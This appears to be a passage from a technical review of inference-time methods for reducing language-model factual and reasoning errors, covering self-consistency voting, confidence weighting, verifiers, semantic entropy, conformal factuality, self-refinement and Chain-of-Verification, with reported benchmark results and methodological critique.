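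Chuang and colleagues compared this method with DoLa on LLaMA-7B. The intervention raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 30.4% to 49.1%, and the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 26.9% to 43.5%. DoLa reached 42.1% and 40.8% on the same two measures. But the intervention had an advantage, because its direction was learned from labelled TruthfulQA examples, whereas DoLa used such questions only to choose a group of layers. On the multiple-choice version, where the model is scored on whether it gives a true answer the highest probability, the intervention barely raised the score, from 25.6% with ordinary decoding to 25.9%, while DoLa reached 32.2%.

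Combining the two approaches can work better than using either alone. On the same multiple-choice measure, the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 36.6% with the intervention, 37.1% with SLED and 43.3% with both.

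## Does generating several candidates and choosing among them help?

ChatGPT gave three different birthdays for Mark Bils. A program can use such disagreement by generating several candidate answers, comparing them, and then picking one, keeping only what they share, or declining to answer.

Picking one of several candidates has clearly improved accuracy in mathematics, but it helps strong models less, and it can't help when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. Keeping only what the candidates share can reduce factual errors, but it makes answers less specific.

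### Voting on whole answers

The best-known method is *self-consistency*, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes several chains of thought at a temperature above zero, and the system returns the most common final answer. If $a_i$ is the answer from chain $i$ out of $N$, the vote chooses

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model, a vote over 40 chains raised GSM8K accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

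Voting can improve on the single most probable chain because many chains may lead to the right answer. Suppose the most probable chain has probability 0.2 and ends in the wrong answer, 27, while four other chains, each with probability 0.15, end in the right answer, 3. A search for the most probable chain returns 27, but a large vote returns 3 because the chains that lead to it have a combined probability of 0.6. If the answer is a single token with no reasoning before it, this advantage disappears because a large vote returns the greedy answer.

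A vote also exaggerates whatever preference the model has. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives five independent samples, each with a 60% chance of being right. The chance that at least three are right is

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.68.$$

If each sample has only a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives 0.32, so voting lowers accuracy. With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any single wrong one. The right answer can therefore win a large vote even if the model produces it only 30% of the time, provided the errors are scattered. This makes voting better suited to arithmetic, where different slips produce different numbers, than to popular misconceptions, where the errors tend to be the same.

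On hard questions, choosing a model's most common answer by vote often picks a wrong one. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models answer 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the typical gain was larger than the typical loss. For example, if a model gets a question right 10% of the time and the vote picks a wrong answer, accuracy on that question falls by only 10 points, but if the model gets a question right 40% of the time and the vote picks the right answer, accuracy rises by 60 points.

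Bahuguna also tested whether agreement among the samples predicts whether the majority answer is correct. Even on the questions where the samples agreed most, Qwen's majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

### Errors that every sample shares

More samples can't correct a mistake that they all make. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this for majority votes. As the number of samples grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the share of questions on which each sample is more likely to be wrong than right. If that share is 30%, the majority is still wrong on those questions even with unlimited samples.

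Correlation between votes also limits how much each extra vote adds. If $\gamma$ is the correlation, then $n$ votes are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten.

Samples from a single model can be much more closely correlated than that. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimated the correlation for tasks such as telling a true answer from a plausible misconception. The median for repeated samples from the same model was 1.00, and a majority vote of three reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

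A vote among different models can still pick a wrong answer, because the models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair, since a user may not know in advance which model is best.

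Reasoning seems to make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. When the questions had no fixed list of options, reasoning cut the number of distinct answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without it. Two matching answers from a reasoning model may therefore be weaker evidence of correctness than they appear.

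### Smaller gains for stronger models

Voting among several answers helps strong models less than small ones. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test five times each. The strongest models gave the same answer all five times on 89–95% of the questions, compared with only 35–45% for small models. When the strongest models were wrong, they were usually wrong all five times, so voting could not correct them. Voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers without making any correct answer wrong, a gain of 1.7 percentage points, while small models gained 3.9 to 4.9 points.

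*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) concludes that users should save voting for difficult problems. Bahuguna's results suggest a limit to that advice, because the model's most common answer to a very difficult problem is often wrong. Voting helps most on moderately difficult questions, where the model sometimes errs but gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. For the small models in *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), the choice of whether to take extra samples affected accuracy more than the choice of how many to take.

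### Giving confident chains more weight

Plain voting counts a confused chain as much as a sound one. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, propose a method called DeepConf that discounts chains in which the model seemed unsure. It measures confidence at token $i$ from the probabilities of the $k$ most probable tokens:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j).$$

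Confidence is higher when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the other tokens become very improbable and an improbable token adds more to the average than a probable one. In the earlier example with March, May and August, confidence is 1.41 at temperature 1 and 2.14 at temperature 0.5, where the distribution is sharper.

Averaging confidence over a whole chain can hide a short passage where the reasoning broke down. DeepConf therefore also measures confidence over parts of the chain, such as the last 2,048 tokens or the least confident stretches. It keeps the most confident 10% or 90% of the chains and weights each remaining chain's vote by its confidence.

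The table shows accuracy with 512 chains per problem on two mathematics contests, the AIME and HMMT. The weighted vote uses average confidence over the whole chain, and the last column uses confidence over the last 2,048 tokens.

| Model | Contest | One chain | Plain vote | Weighted vote, all chains | Weighted vote, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
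| | HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting alone makes almost no difference. The gains come from discarding 90% of the chains, which backfires when the model is confident in a wrong answer, as GPT-OSS-120B was on some HMMT problems. Each contest has only 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% amounts to about one more problem.

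Other researchers have found smaller effects. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), DeepConf-style voting with 128 chains per question changed the results only marginally, except when it kept just the top 10% of chains. That strict filtering worked less well than in the original tests, perhaps because it left only about 13 chains to vote instead of 51. Althoubi tested alternatives to the plain vote in 280 combinations of method, question set and model, and none was significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. He also found that a high probability for the final answer could predict a correct answer when reasoning was off but an error when it was on.

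DeepConf is more convincing as a way to save computation. Its online version generates 16 complete chains to set a confidence threshold, then abandons any new chain whose confidence falls below it. It stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. With GPT-OSS-120B on the AIME, it used 84.7% fewer tokens than a vote over 512 chains and was slightly more accurate. It still used about 1.6 million tokens per problem, equivalent to 78 complete chains.

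### Choosing with a verifier

*Best-of-n* replaces the vote with a *verifier*, a model or program that scores each candidate. The system returns the highest-scoring candidate. A good verifier can find a right answer that appears in only one in twenty candidates, which a vote would miss.

Selection by a poor verifier gets worse as candidates are added, because a larger pool is more likely to include a wrong answer that the verifier scores highly. When Cobbe and colleagues introduced GSM8K, they trained a model to judge solutions, and accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400, then began to fall. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026), a score based on a model's internal activity was only weakly related to correctness, so selection by that score got worse with more samples while voting improved. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*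 (2025) recommends voting when scores take a lot of compute or are unreliable.

A method can also introduce new mistakes even when it raises average accuracy. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separately counts *rescues*, where another method overrules a vote and replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and *regressions*, where it does the reverse. The same counts are useful for voting itself. On the law-school test, one small distilled model gained 98 correct answers through voting and lost 58, for a net gain of 40.

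A verifier can check the steps of a mathematical solution, but it can check a birthday only if it has the correct date or can look it up. Best-of-n therefore still needs a reliable source for such facts.

### Replacing suspect tokens

If a model is confidently wrong about one name, complete answers will usually repeat that name. Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, try to replace only the suspect words. A small model writes three tokens at a time, and a much larger model from the same family checks them. The score for a group of $m$ tokens is

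$$r = \sum_{s=1}^{m} w_s\,\frac{p^*(y_s)}{p(y_s)},$$

where $p^*$ is the large model's probability for a token and $p$ is the small model's. The weights $w_s$ give earlier tokens slightly more influence. A low score means that the small model is much more confident in its words than the large one is.

If the two models agree exactly, the score equals the sum of the weights. The system rejects the group when the score falls below a chosen fraction of that sum, then searches for a replacement:

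1. It extends the text with the small model's two most probable next tokens.
2. It extends each of these paths with two more tokens and keeps the two paths with the best scores.
3. When the replacement is three tokens long, it keeps the best path and lets the small model continue.

Contrastive decoding uses the same ratio, but here the weaker model generates the text. In the earlier example about Washington State's capital, the ratio is 0.83 for Seattle and 4 for Olympia, so the system chooses Olympia whenever it rejects Seattle.

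The table shows each small model's results with greedy decoding, then with monitoring.

| Small model | Monitor | TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 70B | 37.9% → 44.1% | 64.8% → 72.1% | 24.2% → 27.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 70B | 42.4% → 46.1% | 72.4% → 80.8% | 81.4% → 85.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27B | 43.6% → 50.2% | 54.0% → 64.6% | 60.9% → 79.9% |

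The TruthfulQA answers didn't become noticeably vaguer. The share of informative answers fell by 0.2 and 1.2 points for the Llama models and rose by 3.5 for Gemma. On average, the system regenerated between 10% and 39% of the tokens, depending on the model and task. In a speed test on TriviaQA, it took 5.7 times as long per token as greedy decoding, although the throughput figures from the same test imply a slowdown of only 2.7 times. Methods that compare several full answers took 9 to 16 times as long.

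The monitor is about ten times the size of the model it checks, none of the competing methods has access to it, and the baselines don't include the large model answering alone. The results therefore show that a small model can benefit from a larger one's knowledge, but not that this is better than asking the larger model directly. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring can't supply facts that were missing from the training data.

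### Checking a draft against itself

Token-Guard works without a second model. Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, an ICLR paper, check the text at three levels:

1. *Tokens.* Each candidate token gets a score that combines its probability $p$ with how similar its internal representation $h$ is to the average $\bar h$ of the tokens accepted so far: $0.6\cos(h, \bar h) + 0.4\,p$. The system drops tokens that score below 0.4.
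2. *Segments.* Runs of accepted tokens get a second score, which also measures how smoothly the text flows and how well it matches the input. The system accepts segments that score at least 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. In between, it rewrites the weakest token and its neighbours, up to three times.
3. *The whole answer.* The system assembles the segments into candidate chains and scores them for factual support and logical coherence. If the combined score stays below 0.7 after two rounds, it returns "cannot answer".

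Zhu and colleagues tested this mostly on questions about supplied passages. In one passage, a football report, Frank Gore ran for 148 yards in the first half and scored on a 61-yard run. When asked how many yards Gore "scored", Token-Guard answered 61, while other methods answered 148 or found too little information.

The main measure was F1, the overlap between the words of an answer and those of a reference answer. Across seven question sets, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 28.3 with ordinary decoding, 34.7 with the best competing method and 51.0 with Token-Guard. Qwen3-8B averaged 44.3, 45.8 and 54.0. A refusal shares few words with most reference answers, so refusals are unlikely to explain the gain. But F1 doesn't count false statements, so it's unclear how much Token-Guard reduced hallucination.

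Part of Token-Guard's improvement came from its prompts, which tell the model to rely on the passage and use a set answer format. Without these instructions, average F1 on two of the question sets fell from 56.2 to 43.9. Removing the token scores reduced it further, to 37.3, so they also contributed. Token-Guard took about 113 seconds per question, compared with 10 seconds for an ordinary chain of thought, and generated about 15 times as many tokens.

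The token score is also higher for text that is probable and on topic, so a false statement can easily score well. For example, "March" fits a sentence about a birthday as well as "December" does. This check works better for keeping an answer close to a supplied passage than for correcting a fact the model never learned.

### Choosing the next step of reasoning

Other methods use the model's uncertainty to decide where to search. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (da Luz, Brandão and colleagues, 2026) describes PREGU, which writes five partial chains and stops each at the first token where entropy reaches 3 bits. That is the entropy of a choice between eight equally likely tokens. The March, May and August example, at 1.20 bits, wouldn't stop a chain, but an even choice among twelve months would.

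From each stopping point, PREGU tries small changes to the numerical representation of the next token, lets the model continue, and scores the results for correctness and coherence. It chooses the highest-scoring answer. With Llama-3-8B, PREGU reached 82.6% on GSM8K, compared with 73.6% for the best self-consistency setting and 79.4% for Soft Reasoning, the method it extends. On a harder version of the test, PREGU reached 35.2%, compared with 25.7% for self-consistency and 28.2% for Soft Reasoning.

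The self-consistency results come from an earlier study, and da Luz and colleagues don't report how much computation was used, so it isn't clear how the methods compare when given the same amount. The model also judges its own answers. Many of the high-entropy tokens were words such as "For", "Given" and "Since", which open a new step, so high entropy may mark a point where the reasoning could go several ways, not necessarily one where it is about to go wrong.

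Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, compare complete steps instead. The model writes two, four or eight candidates for each step and keeps the one with the highest *self-certainty*, a measure similar to DeepConf's but computed over the whole vocabulary. In several comparisons on competition mathematics, this matched or beat self-consistency with a similar number of tokens. Choosing this way for only the first three steps gave most of the benefit, which suggests that the model's early plan matters most. The tests used models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, so the gains may not carry over to stronger ones.

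Surface confidence can be misleading, so Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, train a small predictor on the model's internal activity. They use reasoning steps labelled true or false to find the attention heads that best separate the two. The predictor scores each candidate step, and the system averages this score with the step's probability. Averaged over five reasoning tests, the method scored 0.6 to 1.5 points higher than self-consistency with three Llama 2 models, and 0.9 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. These gains are small for a method that needs labelled steps and access to the model's internals.

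### Comparing what the answers mean

Vote counting works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but it would treat "Olympia" and "The capital is Olympia" as different answers even though they mean the same thing. One solution, *universal self-consistency*, is to have the model choose which of its answers agrees best with the others. Compared with greedy decoding, this raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.0 points on TriviaQA but lowered it by 0.8 to 11.3 points on GSM8K in Chang and colleagues' tests with four samples.

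*Semantic entropy* uses the comparison to flag a doubtful answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2024. Their system samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates entropy over the groups, where $p(c)$ is the probability that an answer falls in group $c$:

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c).$$

The three birthdays ChatGPT gave for Bils form three groups, so with equal weights their semantic entropy is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Three differently worded answers that all name Olympia form one group, so their semantic entropy is zero. Ordinary entropy would treat both cases as disagreement.

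Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy. The method is designed to detect arbitrary inventions, which change from sample to sample. If a model repeats a learned misconception every time, semantic entropy is zero. The method also needs several complete answers, so it is better for checking a finished answer than for guiding one token by token.

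A system can use such a warning to abstain. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested this on agents, which take a series of actions before they answer. A vote over three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 points, because an early wrong action often led runs to the same wrong answer. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points, to 87–88%, for three of the four models, but those models then answered only 54–62% of the questions.

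### Keeping only what the samples support

Abstaining discards anything the samples have in common. The three dates for Bils all included the year 1958, which was correct. Yona and colleagues designed *decoding with response aggregation* to keep such information. The model answers a question several times, then receives its answers and writes the most specific one that is consistent with all of them. For Bils, this would be "1958". If the answers have nothing useful in common, the model abstains.

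They tested the method on GRANOLA-EQ, their set of questions with correct answers at several levels of detail. Accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on average, and by more for obscure people and places. This gain depends on a grader that accepts coarser answers. SimpleQA's grader doesn't, so the same behaviour could lower a model's score there. In the Bils example, the method leaves out a day and month that the model can't reliably supply, but it doesn't give the model any new information.

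Longer answers contain many claims, some better supported than others. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set a target error rate and remove claims until the answer meets it. The method works as follows:

1. The system splits an answer into separate claims and scores the model's confidence in each one, for example by the share of other samples that support it.
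2. People check the claims in answers to $n$ calibration questions. For each question, the system finds the lowest cut-off that leaves only true claims.
3. It sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the target error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, it removes every claim that scores below this cut-off.

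With 99 calibration questions and a target error rate of 10%, the system uses the 90th cut-off. If new questions resemble the calibration questions, there is at least a 90% chance that everything left in an answer is true. Instead of removing a claim, the system can weaken it, for example from "March 22, 1958" to "1958". Mohri and Hashimoto reached 80–90% correctness on biographies, short factual questions and mathematics while keeping most of the original output.

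The guarantee is an average over questions, so it can hold overall while the error rate is much higher for questions about obscure people. An empty answer also counts as correct because it contains no false claims, so users need to check how much the method removes as well as whether it meets the target.

Both methods reduce false statements by making answers less specific according to an explicit rule, which makes it possible to report what was left out. A system that aggregates answers can show the user that its samples agreed only on the year, and one that filters claims can list those it removed. Generic wording can also avoid errors, but the reader can't tell what the model left out.

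A less specific answer is right when a false detail would do more harm than a missing one and the broader claim is still useful. "Born in 1958" is enough for a short profile of an economist, and a made-up birthday would make the profile worse. If a form requires a full date, the system should look up the birthday or report it as unknown. Similarly, a mathematics solution that keeps the sound early steps but drops the final answer may omit what the user asked for.

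The two methods differ when the samples agree on something false. If every sample said that Bils was born in 1985, response aggregation would return 1985. Conformal factuality could also keep that claim, but if such errors were common among the calibration questions, its cut-off would rise until the overall target was met. When a model is often confidently wrong, meeting the target could mean removing nearly everything it wrote.

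## Does asking a model to check and rewrite its answer help?

A system can show a model its own draft and ask it to fix the mistakes. This needs only the finished text, so it works with any chatbot. It helps most when checking an answer is easier than producing one. Models can often spot a missing requirement, or recognise a false claim when asked about it separately. But when told only to review their reasoning, they have often replaced right answers with wrong ones.

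### Draft, feedback, rewrite

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it. The model repeated the last two steps up to four times, and each rewriting prompt included all the earlier drafts and feedback. The prompts contained examples of useful feedback, which pointed to a particular phrase and proposed a specific change.

In one of their examples, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the model vaguely replies that it's a great way to socialise and stay active, which is true of most sports. The feedback is that the reply gives no information about table tennis. The new version mentions quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination, and asks whether the user has played before.

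Judges preferred GPT-4's refined conversational replies to its first drafts 74.6% of the time, but refinement raised its accuracy on grade-school mathematics only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics problems was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, accuracy rose by more than 5 points.

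Self-Refine can therefore make a generic reply more specific, but none of its seven tasks tested whether the added details were true.

### Checking facts one at a time

*Chain-of-Verification* is aimed directly at false facts. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims.
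3. It answers these questions. In the stricter versions, it can't see the draft while doing so.
4. It rewrites the draft to agree with its answers.

In one example, a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked separately where each was born, the model correctly answers Chicago and Boston, so the final list leaves both out.

Hiding the draft matters because models tend to repeat claims already in their context, as in hallucination snowballing. Only about 17% of the names in Llama 65B's lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the check questions correctly. Open questions such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" worked better than yes-or-no questions, because models tend to agree with a claim stated in the question, whether or not it is true.

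*The Future of Facts* (2026) suggests another reason why separate checks can work. In its experiments, a model needed less exposure to a fact in training to verify it than to produce it. The model could therefore recognise some correct answers that it couldn't produce.

Like voting, separate checks can't catch an error the model makes every time it is asked. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a similar warning about specialised fields such as engineering.

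### Fewer false facts, but also fewer facts

Dhuliawala and colleagues had Llama 65B write short biographies and measured their factual precision with an automatic checker. The last two columns below are approximate because they multiply the average precision by the average number of facts.

| Method | Factual precision | Facts per biography | True facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
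| Questions and answers in one prompt, with the draft | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Each question answered separately | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Separate answers, then an explicit comparison with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The best version raised precision by 15.5 points, but the biographies contained about a quarter fewer facts. The method didn't increase the number of true facts, but it is still valuable because it removed about half of the false facts and only about 5% of the true ones. Deleting facts at random would have left precision unchanged on average. When the researchers cut another model's biographies to ten sentences, precision barely rose, from 41.3% to 42.7%.

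The method had a bigger drawback on lists, where it removed correct names as well as wrong ones. For questions like the one about politicians, the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The draft was therefore better for a user who wanted as many correct names as possible.

Revision can add correct answers as well as delete wrong ones. On questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when, revision raised precision from 40% to 50% and the share of correct answers that the model found from 38% to 46%.

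### The case against self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that models couldn't improve their reasoning without outside feedback. Earlier studies had reported large gains, but their systems stopped revising once the model's answer matched the known correct answer, so a right answer could never become wrong.

The researchers ran up to two rounds of revision with and without this help.

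| Model | Test | First answer | Revised without help | Revised, stopping when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column is weak evidence about self-correction because CommonsenseQA questions have only five options. If GPT-3.5 had kept its right answers and made up to two random guesses among the untried options on each remaining question, its accuracy would have risen to about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

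When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers without help, it kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. It made right answers wrong more often than it corrected wrong ones. It did much worse on CommonsenseQA, probably because the wrong options are plausible and asking the model to look for problems makes it more likely to switch. Huang and colleagues also tried three review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and all of them lowered accuracy.

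"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" found another problem with earlier evidence. One Self-Refine task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt didn't clearly tell the model to include them all. The feedback then pointed out the missing ones. Revision had raised coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%, but putting the full instruction in the first prompt gave 82% with no revision. Revising that better draft lowered coverage to 75%.

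The other problem was the amount of computation required. When several copies of ChatGPT criticised one another's solutions, they reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K with nine responses, compared with 88.2% for a simple vote among the same number of responses.

### When a second look pays

Whether revision raises accuracy depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the *recovery rate* $R$, the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, from the *harm rate* $H$, the share of right answers that it spoils. If the initial accuracy is $A$, the change in accuracy is

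$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH.$$

If a model's initial accuracy is 50%, revision raises accuracy when the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers it corrects) is higher than the harm rate (the share of right answers it makes wrong). At 95% initial accuracy, the recovery rate has to be more than 19 times the harm rate, because there are 19 right answers for every wrong one.

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks, though not every model on every benchmark. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. In a separate comparison on BoolQ, average accuracy fell with all five review prompts. More forceful instructions to change the answer did more harm than good.

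Some gains were large. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, as it corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 19% of its right ones to wrong ones. But it started very low compared with its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, which scored 81.4% in Chang and colleagues' tests, so the second pass may have been completing work that was left unfinished after the first prompt. At the same two rates, a model that started at 80% would lose about 8 percentage points.

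A system can try to predict which answers are worth revising. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% at first, 72.3% after revising every answer and 86.0% after revising only the selected ones. Selection can also miss helpful revisions. Revising every answer raised one coding model's accuracy on causal inference from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the selective system left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats the selection results as exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every test was independent of the tuning.

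Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found more encouraging results with newer models. They used a logic puzzle in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a formula holds. A solution is hard to find but, unlike a person's birthday, easy to check without looking anything up. A second pass raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%. Across five models, it turned right answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the puzzles.

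The gains were smaller on expert-level multiple-choice questions. Haiku rose from 11.0% to 13.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 34.2% to 35.4%, but neither change was statistically significant. In the word game Codenames, Haiku changed its clue on about 99% of turns and its score fell. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with voting, so their results don't show that revision is the best use of the extra computation.

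### Revision, voting and agreement between models

*Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (March 2026) compared three strategies on a mix of science, mathematics and coding problems.

| Strategy | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among six sampled answers | 56.2% | 64.9% |
| Accept only when two models agree | 48.7% | 47.4% |
| Criticise and revise one answer | 47.2% | 50.6% |

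Voting raised the score by 8.7 points and self-reflection by 3.4, which suggests that voting helps more. Their final scores can't be used to rank them because each strategy has a different baseline.

Single-model answers were correct 48.7% of the time, and the system accepted 47.4% of cases after comparing two models. The accepted cases could include many wrong answers, so the paper shouldn't treat the closeness of these figures as a sign that agreement can stand in for correctness. It doesn't report accuracy among the accepted cases, which would show how often agreement meant a correct answer.

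### Over-correction and the number of rounds

Revision can make answers to easy problems worse, because most of them are already right. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Deep Thought*, call this *over-correction*. In their tests, plain Self-Refine lowered Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 57.1% to 56.6%, and GPT-3.5's from 66.6% to 66.4%. Adding Self-Refine to a vote also made the vote slightly worse.

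CoFiCot revises solutions only for problems that seem difficult. It generates 40 solutions to each problem and estimates difficulty from how much they disagree, how highly a separate scoring model rates the most common answer, and how many steps the model predicts the problem will take. Easy problems go straight to a final selection among the existing solutions. For the others, a second scoring model looks for the first faulty step in each solution. CoFiCot keeps the steps before that one and has the model rewrite the rest.

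For example, many solutions gave 120 as the number of ways to arrange the letters of "APPLE", which treats the two Ps as different. The scoring model flagged the step that applied the formula, and the answering model then divided by two to get 60.

With Llama-3-8B, CoFiCot reached 91.8% on GSM8K and 47.9% on the harder MATH problems. Revising the answer to every problem lowered these scores to 88.5% and 45.1%. The GSM8K result fits over-correction, but the similar loss on MATH suggests that over-correcting easy problems isn't the whole explanation. CoFiCot also uses separately trained models to locate errors, so it isn't pure self-correction. In another test, a better step checker raised MATH accuracy from 48.3% to 54.9%.

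The best number of revision rounds also varies by model. In *From Implicit Exploration to Structured Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), models followed step-by-step guidelines and revised each step before moving on. GPT-4o did best with one round per step and GPT-4o-mini with two, and both got worse with more. Revision lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 63.5% to 58.4% but raised the similarly sized Qwen3-8B's from 80.3% to 82.0%.

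Using a stronger model to revise a weaker model's steps generally helped. The guidelines came from solved examples and listed common mistakes, so this method also gave the model more information than a simple request to check would.

### Bringing in new evidence

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) tested the same checking procedure with and without outside evidence. In the full version, the model searches Google, reads a short extract from the top result, criticises its answer and revises it, up to three times. In the version without search, the model writes the "evidence" itself. The table shows how often ChatGPT's answer exactly matched a reference answer, on 500 questions from each set.

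| Question set | First answer | Self-check only | Check with search | Vote among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (ambiguous questions) | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% | 52.6% |
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| HotpotQA (several facts combined) | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% | 35.8% |

Search accounted for most of the improvement on all three datasets, although on TriviaQA a vote without search did just as well. With an older OpenAI model, self-checking alone lowered accuracy on AmbigNQ from 44.2% to 42.0%, while checking with search raised it to 50.0%.

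Outside evidence made less difference when ChatGPT solved GSM8K problems by writing short programs. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.0% when the model checked its program unaided, and to 78.2% when it also saw the result of running the code. A model can compare a program with the question line by line, much as it can check a logic puzzle. The older model improved only with the code results, which raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 72.2%. Without them, its accuracy fell to 68.3%.

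### Models trained to check themselves

The 2023 objection concerned models without specific training in revising their answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) showed that such training can reduce the harm. A model trained with its method, SCoRe, scored 4.4 points higher on MATH on its second attempt than on its first. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training. Most of the benefit came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, a rate that fell from 15.8% to 1.4%.

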